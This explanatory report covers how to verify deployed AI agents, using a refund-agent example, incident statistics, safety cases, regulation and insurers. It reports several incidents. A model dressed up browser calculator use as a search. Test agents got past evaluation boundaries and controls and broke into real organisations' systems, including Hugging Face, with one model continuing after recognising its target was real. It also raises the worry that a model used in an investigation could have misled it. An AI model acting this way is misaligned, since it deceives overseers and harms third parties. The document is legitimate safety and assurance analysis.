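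Some forecasts were much worse. For example, GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, and say they have since fixed the main suspected cause.

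The method predicted changes better than OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before. Among kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the existing tests. Williams and colleagues had also expected it to be more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. It was more accurate for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on average, by the measure they had registered beforehand. Where the rate changed substantially, it was more accurate in 8 of 11 cases, but a developer does not know before release which rates will change.

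The researchers registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts in March 2026. They then improved the simulation and registered the main set in April, after the model's release but before they had looked at the outcomes.

The forecast and the outcome can also agree and still be wrong, because the same grader produced both. If the grader misses half of the lies in both the simulation and real use, the forecast will look accurate, but the true rate of lying will be twice the forecast.

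The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and products built on OpenAI's API. The results are therefore weak evidence about a retailer's agent, but the retailer could apply the method to its own logs. It would still need other tests for new tricks and for rare failures, because OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. For those rare failures, the retailer could use weighted sampling or extreme-value forecasts.

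Agents are harder to simulate because a new model may take actions the old one never took, and the test has to supply the results. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used a language model to simulate the tools' responses, working from about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave this model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without these aids. Chance would give 50%, but a tool response can be convincing and still be wrong.

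Outside evaluators generally cannot see private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. They are accurate enough to distinguish common problems from rare ones, but would often miss a 50% increase in a problem's frequency.

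### Agents that left their test environments

In 2026, agents that Anthropic and OpenAI were testing reached the systems of real organisations. Both companies were running cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model tries to break into a practice target. The models had not been released for these uses, but the tests caused real harm, so a verifier should treat such a test as a deployment with its own operational design domain.

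Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a written boundary that was not enforced. The company told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected, and the two that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

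The false statement about internet access also made it harder for the models to recognise that they had left the domain, since they mistook real systems for part of the exercise. One model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but an older one continued after reaching the same conclusion. Anthropic warns against reading much into this difference, because the three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

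OpenAI had technical controls on the boundary, but its agents got around them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents communicated through unauthorised channels, gained internet access and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI missed chances to stop them. One of its teams had seen disallowed internet access in late May, but the people handling a related security incident in July did not know how significant it was. A monitoring tool also raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack.

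Before the next test of this kind, staff can check the boundary by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment. They also need a rule, written in advance, for which alerts stop the test. The on-call staff had to decide during the event whether an unfamiliar pattern was serious. A rule such as "any contact with an outside system ends the run" would leave less to their judgement.

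Anthropic's six runs amount to 4.3 per 100,000, but this is not an incident rate for its customers, because the models' task was to attack something and they ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its public products. Four of the six runs also involved the same organisation and scenario, so those four are not independent.

The number of incidents depends on what is counted. Anthropic reports six runs and three incidents. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, covers all of them. The entry is dated 1 September, although the events took place between April and July. A chart based on entry dates would show them as one incident in September.

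### Counting incidents in conversations and logs

A car crash usually leaves damage, but an agent's mistake may leave only a log entry. Ordinary software can find every logged mistake that breaks an exact rule, such as a refund above $50 without approval. Other mistakes take judgement to identify, such as treating a lie as true. The retailer can look for these with an automated classifier, user reports, and staff who read a random sample.

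User reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to define. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find such failures from how users respond in conversation. This works when a user notices the mistake and objects. A customer who gets an undeserved refund has no reason to complain, so user reports would miss most of the incidents the retailer wants to count.

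A classifier can read every conversation, but it misses some incidents and raises false alarms. The number of conversations it flags is

flagged = incidents × detection rate + other conversations × false-alarm rate

Suppose the retailer's classifier detects 80% of incidents and wrongly flags 0.1% of all other conversations. In a month with 1 million conversations, it would produce these counts:

| True incidents | Incidents detected | False alarms | Conversations flagged |
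|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 80 | 1,000 | 1,080 |
| 200 | 160 | 1,000 | 1,160 |

With 100 true incidents, the raw count is almost 11 times too high. If the number of true incidents doubled, the raw count would rise by only 7%, which the retailer could easily overlook.

The retailer can rearrange the formula to estimate the true share of incidents:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

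With 1,080 flags, this gives about 100 incidents. But the result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the retailer thought the rate was 0.09% instead of 0.1%, it would estimate about 225 incidents, and at 0.11% the estimate would be negative.

For rare incidents, having staff read every flagged conversation is better. They would remove the false alarms and confirm up to 80 incidents. If they wrongly dismissed one in ten real incidents, as might happen when most alerts are false, the count would fall to 72.

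The 20 incidents the classifier missed are much harder to find, because they are scattered among almost 999,000 unflagged conversations. A random sample of 10,000 has only about an 18% chance of including one. Even if staff found none, there could still be about 300 missed incidents by the 3 ÷ n rule. Staff can improve their chances by reading more of the conversations the classifier scored just below its threshold, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling, as in importance sampling. They can also measure the detection rate by planting known incidents in a copy of the logs, as testers do with faults.

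False-alarm rates in real traffic can be far above 0.1%. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, often because users were informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Suppose a company used this classifier to remove outsiders' deliberate tests from its exposure count, and 1,000 of its million conversations were such tests. The classifier would also remove about 54,000 ordinary conversations.

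Counts also change when the classifier improves. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI used what it had learned to improve its monitor's detection of the behaviour involved. If an update raised the retailer's detection rate from 50% to 80%, the number of confirmed incidents would rise by 60% even if the agent had not changed. The retailer can avoid a false trend by running the new classifier on its old logs. It should also measure the detection rate on incidents that the developers did not use to improve the classifier, since a monitor improved using one incident may detect repeats of it well but miss other kinds.

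## Judging the risk of a significant incident

The retailer found 31 wrongful refunds in an audited month, compared with a forecast of 13.9, and asks a verifier whether the agent may keep paying refunds. At $40 each, the 31 refunds cost only $1,240. The verifier is more concerned about a rarer, more serious event, and has to judge how likely it is from a record in which it has not yet happened.

### Fixing the threshold and the tolerable rate

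Suppose the retailer and the verifier agreed before the agent's release that an incident is significant if it and any linked incidents cost $1,000 or more in total, or if it discloses another customer's data. They also agreed to tolerate an average of one significant incident a year, equivalent to one in 12 million conversations.

If all 14 refunds in untested situations came from the same trick, a forwarded email with a false approval, their combined loss is $560. Setting the threshold at $500 afterwards would make this a significant incident.

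The tolerable rate also depends on how people will react to harm from a machine. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) quotes Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, as saying that a tenfold improvement on human drivers is "nowhere near good enough". Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year, and he thought that even 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster.

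### Combining the tests with the field record

The verifier now has an estimate from tests and a count of incidents from real use. Bayesian inference combines them by updating a prior, a distribution of belief about the incident rate before the new data. For counts of incidents, the gamma distribution is a convenient prior because it works like an imaginary earlier record with its own incidents and exposure.

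The verifier decides that the test forecast deserves as much weight as 0.2 million real conversations. At 13.9 per million, that is 2.78 imaginary refunds. The updated estimate is

(2.78 + 31) ÷ (0.2 + 1) ≈ 28 wrongful refunds per million conversations

with a 95% interval from about 19 to 38. The weight of 0.2 million is a judgement, and the result depends on it:

| Weight of the test forecast, in conversations | Estimated wrongful refunds per million |
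|---|---|
| None | 31.0 |
| 0.2 million | 28.2 |
| 1 million | 22.5 |
| 5 million | 16.8 |

A retailer that trusts its tests too much can make a bad month look almost normal.

The verifier has to know why the forecast failed before using any of these figures. The gamma prior makes the conflict between the forecast and the count hard to see. It is worth only 0.2 million conversations, which makes it so wide that a count of 31 or more has a chance of about 5%, instead of 1 in 19,000. The formula then averages two figures that describe different things.

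Only 11 of the 31 refunds came from failures that the forecast covered. Combining the forecast with those 11 gives (2.78 + 11) ÷ 1.2, or about 11.5 per million. The other 20 refunds add 20 per million, so the total is about 31.5 per million, and the estimate of 28 is too low. Fixing the causes of those 20 should reduce the rate, but the retailer needs new data to show that it has.

### Severe outcomes that have not happened yet

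None of the 31 wrongful refunds on record was significant. If a share s of all wrongful refunds were significant, the chance of seeing none among 31 would be (1 − s)³¹. That chance falls to 5% when s is about 9%, so the record is compatible with a share of up to about 9%. At 28 wrongful refunds a month, that share would mean roughly 2.6 significant incidents a month, about 31 times the tolerable rate.

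Counting minor refunds has hardly helped the retailer judge this risk. Even without that count, the 3 ÷ n rule gives an upper limit of 3 significant incidents a month after one month of a million conversations with none. Lowering the limit to one a year in this way would take 36 months without a significant incident.

The calculation also assumes that the refunds are independent. If 14 of them came from one trick, there are only about 18 independent cases. The upper limit on the significant share then rises to about 15%, or 4.3 incidents a month.

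Minor incidents can also add up to a significant one when customers share an exploit. If seven customers each use it to get three $50 refunds, they can take $1,050 without approval, although every refund is within the limits. Records from a month when nobody shared an exploit are poor evidence of what would happen if somebody did.

Daily checks address this more directly than a longer count. A trick that gets $50 refunds reaches $1,000 with the 20th, so staff have to catch one of the first 19. If they check a random tenth of refunds as the agent pays them, they have about a 14% chance of missing all 19, compared with about 0.4% if they check a quarter. This assumes that they recognise the trick when they see it and can stop it at once.

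### Conservative Bayesian inference

A gamma prior assigns a probability to every possible rate, and few assessors could defend them all. Bishop, Littlewood, Strigini, Zhao and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference for assessors who can defend only one or two statements about a system. The method uses the prior least favourable to the claim among all those consistent with these statements.

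Suppose the verifier is 90% confident, from evidence other than the field record, that significant incidents average no more than one in ten years. The claim to support is the weaker one that they average no more than one a year. The least favourable prior puts the 90% at exactly one in ten years and the other 10% just above one a year. An unacceptable system at that rate is the hardest to tell apart from an acceptable one, because it is the most likely to produce a clean record. After t years without a significant incident, the odds that the claim is true are at least

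θ ÷ (1 − θ) × e^(t × (1 − 0.1))

where θ is the prior confidence, and 1 and 0.1 are the two rates per year. For 95% confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1. With θ at 90% they start at 9 to 1, so t = ln(19 ÷ 9) ÷ 0.9, or about 0.83 years.

| Prior confidence in one incident in ten years or fewer | Clean months needed for 95% confidence in one a year or fewer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 69 |
| 50% | 39 |
| 80% | 21 |
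| 90% | 10 |
| No prior, using the 3 ÷ n rule | 36 |

The guarantee holds for any prior consistent with the stated belief, as long as incidents are independent and the rate stays constant. The calculation assumes the belief is justified, so an assessor who states 90% without good reason shortens the observation period by more than two years but gets a worthless result.

The guarantee also depends on the record containing no significant incidents. After one such incident, the least favourable prior is one that placed all the favourable belief on a rate of practically zero. The incident rules out that rate, so the guarantee no longer holds unless the assessor had also stated a lowest plausible rate.

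Bloomfield and Rushby use a version in which the prior belief is that a system has no faults at all. With 95% confidence in this, they say, n hours without failure make another 10n hours without failure likely. The least favourable case shows how likely. If x is the chance that a faulty system would have survived the n hours, the chance of a failure in the next 10n is

0.05 × (x − x¹¹) ÷ (0.95 + 0.05x)

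which is never more than about 3.6%. With no testing at all, the limit would be 5%, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior belief. Without that belief, n clean hours give only about an even chance of surviving another n, Bloomfield and Rushby note. By the same reasoning, the chance of surviving another 10n is about 9%.

### Why very high confidence requires understanding

Airliners are an example of where such a strong prior can come from. A catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the life of an aircraft type, or about one in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years, or more than 100 years with 1,000 copies running continuously. Engineers instead examine the design until they have good reason to believe it contains few or no faults, then support that belief with a feasible amount of testing.

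Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers cannot yet examine a trained model in this way, so they would trust the model as little as possible and surround it with simpler components, called guards, that engineers can understand and check. The refund agent's payment system is a guard. Cars are harder to protect, since a guard that checks for pedestrians also needs machine learning to detect them.

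The argument is weaker for risks that are merely uncommon. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that statistical tests, experience and modest analysis can support a plausible case when the stakes are modest. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles, for example, are about nine million hours at 30 miles per hour. If a type of failure had never occurred in that time, the 3 ÷ n rule would put the upper bound on its rate at about one in three million hours. That is useful evidence about injuries, but the bound is more than 300 times the rate allowed by the standard for airliners.

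Understanding the parts of a system is not enough if the requirements are wrong. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) attribute accidents of modern aircraft to requirements that did not cover the hazards, and report that none resulted from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. The retailer has made a similar mistake. Its payment system correctly enforces a limit for each customer, but nobody wrote a requirement for groups of customers who share a trick.

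### A safety case and its defeaters

A safety case shows how the domain, the tests and the incident records together support a decision. It divides a main claim into smaller ones until evidence supports each one. For the refund agent, the main claim is that significant incidents average no more than one a year. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, the evidence for it or the inference from the evidence to the claim.

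| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The payment system and database enforce the domain's limits, whatever the agent does | Review of their code, and tests that force each kind of exit | Seven customers can take $1,050 within the limits |
| Inside the domain, the agent seldom pays a wrongful refund | Weighted test results and coverage scores | No test included a forwarded email |
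| Real use agrees with the tests | An audit of every refund for a month | The audit found 31 wrongful refunds, not 13.9 |
| Staff will stop a new trick before it costs $1,000 | Daily checks, and drills with planted fraud | Checking only a tenth of refunds misses too much |
| The version in use is the one the verifier assessed | Version records for each conversation | The model's developer changes it without notice |

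These claims are connected by the argument that no single customer can take $1,000 without approval, so a loss of that size would require many refunds obtained with the same trick, which staff would notice before the total reached $1,000. The database limit addresses the other kind of significant incident, disclosure of another customer's data. A verifier should test the connecting argument as hard as the evidence. This argument omits approved refunds, so a customer who also fools the staff could reach $1,000 by collecting $100 on each of ten orders.

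Bloomfield and Rushby describe hazard analysis, checking the requirements and the overall safety case as the most important and failure-prone parts of the process. They want people to challenge the case as well as build it. One way is to pay somebody outside the team to write defeaters, and give them the failed tests and the incident log. The developers must then answer each defeater with evidence, change the system, or record the remaining doubt so that the verifier can weigh it. If a defeater goes unanswered because the deadline arrived, it should count against the claim.

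### Making the decision

The verifier has four options:

| Decision | When it is appropriate | Application to the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The upper limit on the risk is tolerable and no serious defeater is open | Not yet, because the limit is far above one a year and the forecast failed |
| Restrict | An enforceable limit removes the main doubt | Send conversations with forwarded text to staff, and check a quarter of refunds on the day |
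| Require more evidence | The developers can settle the doubt without intolerable risk | Repair the tests, make a new forecast and compare it with another audited month |
| Refuse | The possible harm is intolerable and nothing reliable limits it | Would apply if the agent could make unlimited bank transfers |

In this case, the verifier should restrict the agent and require more evidence. Wrongful refunds are cheap, staff can reverse the restriction, and another month of use will show whether the new forecast is better.

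The retailer can also release the agent in stages, a method Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. Initially, a new system needs to be safe only for its first year, when few copies are in use. If those copies run for 100,000 hours in total, 10,000 hours of clean tests are enough, given the 95% prior confidence. Each clean year then supports a larger release the next year.

Koopman objects to bootstrapping that relies only on tests and growing experience, but accepts it when there is a justified prior belief. Without one, each doubling of total exposure has about an even chance of bringing a failure. Early users also face more uncertainty than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that this is ethical if the risk at the start is already tolerable and experience only lowers the estimate.

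The retailer has no 95% prior for the refund agent, so it cannot use the tenfold rule. It can still move from 10,000 conversations a month to 100,000 and then to a million, because the payment system limits the cost of each mistake and staff learn from each one. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps operating and some repairs are imperfect. This approach doesn't help where a single failure would be intolerable, because it depends on learning from failures.

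### Approval authorities

Under UN Regulation No. 185, which is due to take effect in early 2027 at the earliest, an approval authority will decide whether an automated vehicle may enter the market. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the authority will review the safety case and audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis to check whether it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. The vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

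The regulation has a non-binding counterpart for countries with other legal systems, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Sidley explains that authorities using the counterpart may ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests, but that it contains no numerical performance standard. The binding regulation has the same technical basis. Its drafters rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on tests with a fixed pass mark, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

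This gives the authority a great deal of discretion, and its decision affects other participating countries because they recognise each other's approvals. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether the rules on an authority's competence would also apply to authorities that receive an approval from another country. The British delegate answered that they apply only to the authority granting the approval. A manufacturer could therefore look for the least demanding authority, and other countries would depend on that authority's skill. Shared guidance could reduce the differences between authorities, but Inside Global Tech reports that in February 2026 delegates were still discussing audit procedures and how much a safety case should document.

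### California's verification organisations

Under California's SB 813, which the governor approved on 9 September 2026, companies may choose whether to hire "independent verification organizations" that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. By 1 January 2028, a state agency must publish criteria for these organizations and develop procedures for suspending or removing those that fall short. The law sets no date for designating the first one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

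The law defines a type of audit that covers a company's internal controls, processes or systems for complying with state law. An earlier version, shown in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), instead defined it as checking whether the AI system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. A company can have good controls and still have an agent that fails too often, so readers of an audit under the law should check whether the auditor measured the system itself.

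Legislators also reduced the legal benefit of passing. In early drafts, certification was a defence against claims for injury or property damage. Later drafts made it only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final text, a court can treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive. This weakens the incentive to hire a verifier, but it also prevents a lenient one from shielding a company from the courts. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards of independence, according to CIO Dive.

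### Insurers

An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has reason to examine the evidence carefully. It can refuse cover, charge more if the logs are poor, or require a retailer to keep staff approval for large refunds. It also sees claims from many clients, so it may learn about a new trick before any single retailer does.

An insurer's estimates depend heavily on losses being independent. Suppose 500 retailers each have a 2% chance a year of a data leak that costs $100,000. The expected cost is $1 million a year, and if the leaks are independent, the total will usually be within about $600,000 of that. If all 500 retailers use AI agents built on the same model and one exploit works on all of them, the expected cost is unchanged, but there is a 2% chance a year of a $50 million loss. The insurer might respond by capping its payments or excluding such events, leaving the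 retailers to bear the largest losses.

An insurer can profitably insure a dangerous activity by charging a high price, so its willingness to sell a policy doesn't mean it has judged the risk acceptable. Its calculation also leaves out harm that nobody can claim for, such as when the agent wrongly refuses a customer, who then gives up.

### Access, independence and cost

A verifier who sees only what the developer selects can check the developer's argument but can't tell whether something is missing from it. To judge the refund agent, the verifier needs the raw logs, the versions, the exposure figures, the failed tests and a copy of the system to run new tests on. Some authorities can demand such material. In June 2026 the EU appointed a panel of 60 independent experts under the AI Act, and a third of its members can ask the European Commission to demand documents from a model's provider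 (TNW, *California is deciding who may verify AI*, 2026).

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, faced problems of access, independence and cost when it investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, far too many for a few people to read closely in the two days planned. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read the messages, and the work took six days. OpenAI provided the computing credits for this work, worth about $400,000, for free.

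A version of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had lied or deliberately misled them. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report for METR, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied heavily on AI. TNW reports that Sean O hEigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge criticised the field for using "currently flawed tools to supplement completely inadequate human time".

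None of this shows that METR's findings are wrong, but a verifier in that position should check the model's reading independently. If people read 300 random messages and agree with the model on all of them, it probably misreads no more than 1% of the total. That could still be 700 messages, and a model could hide something by misreporting only a few. People therefore also need to read the messages that support the main conclusions, and a model from another developer could search for messages that the first one left out.

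SB 813's rules on independence would deal with only part of the problem. A designated organisation may take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Free credits can meet that condition, but the investigation would still depend on the company, which could stop supplying them. SB 813 also directs the state agency to consider whether a verifier has any operational dependence on the company. An organisation that needs the company's own model to read the evidence would find it hard to deny such dependence. A fund that all developers pay into but none controls could buy the computing time instead.

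Cost also limits how much verification is sensible. The refund agent now loses $1,240 a month, so $400,000 would cover about 27 years of wrongful refunds. The retailer would do better to spend a small part of that on daily checks and a limit on forwarded emails. An inquiry as large as METR's makes sense when the system could do far more damage than we would expect from its record so far, and when no simple guard can cap the harm.
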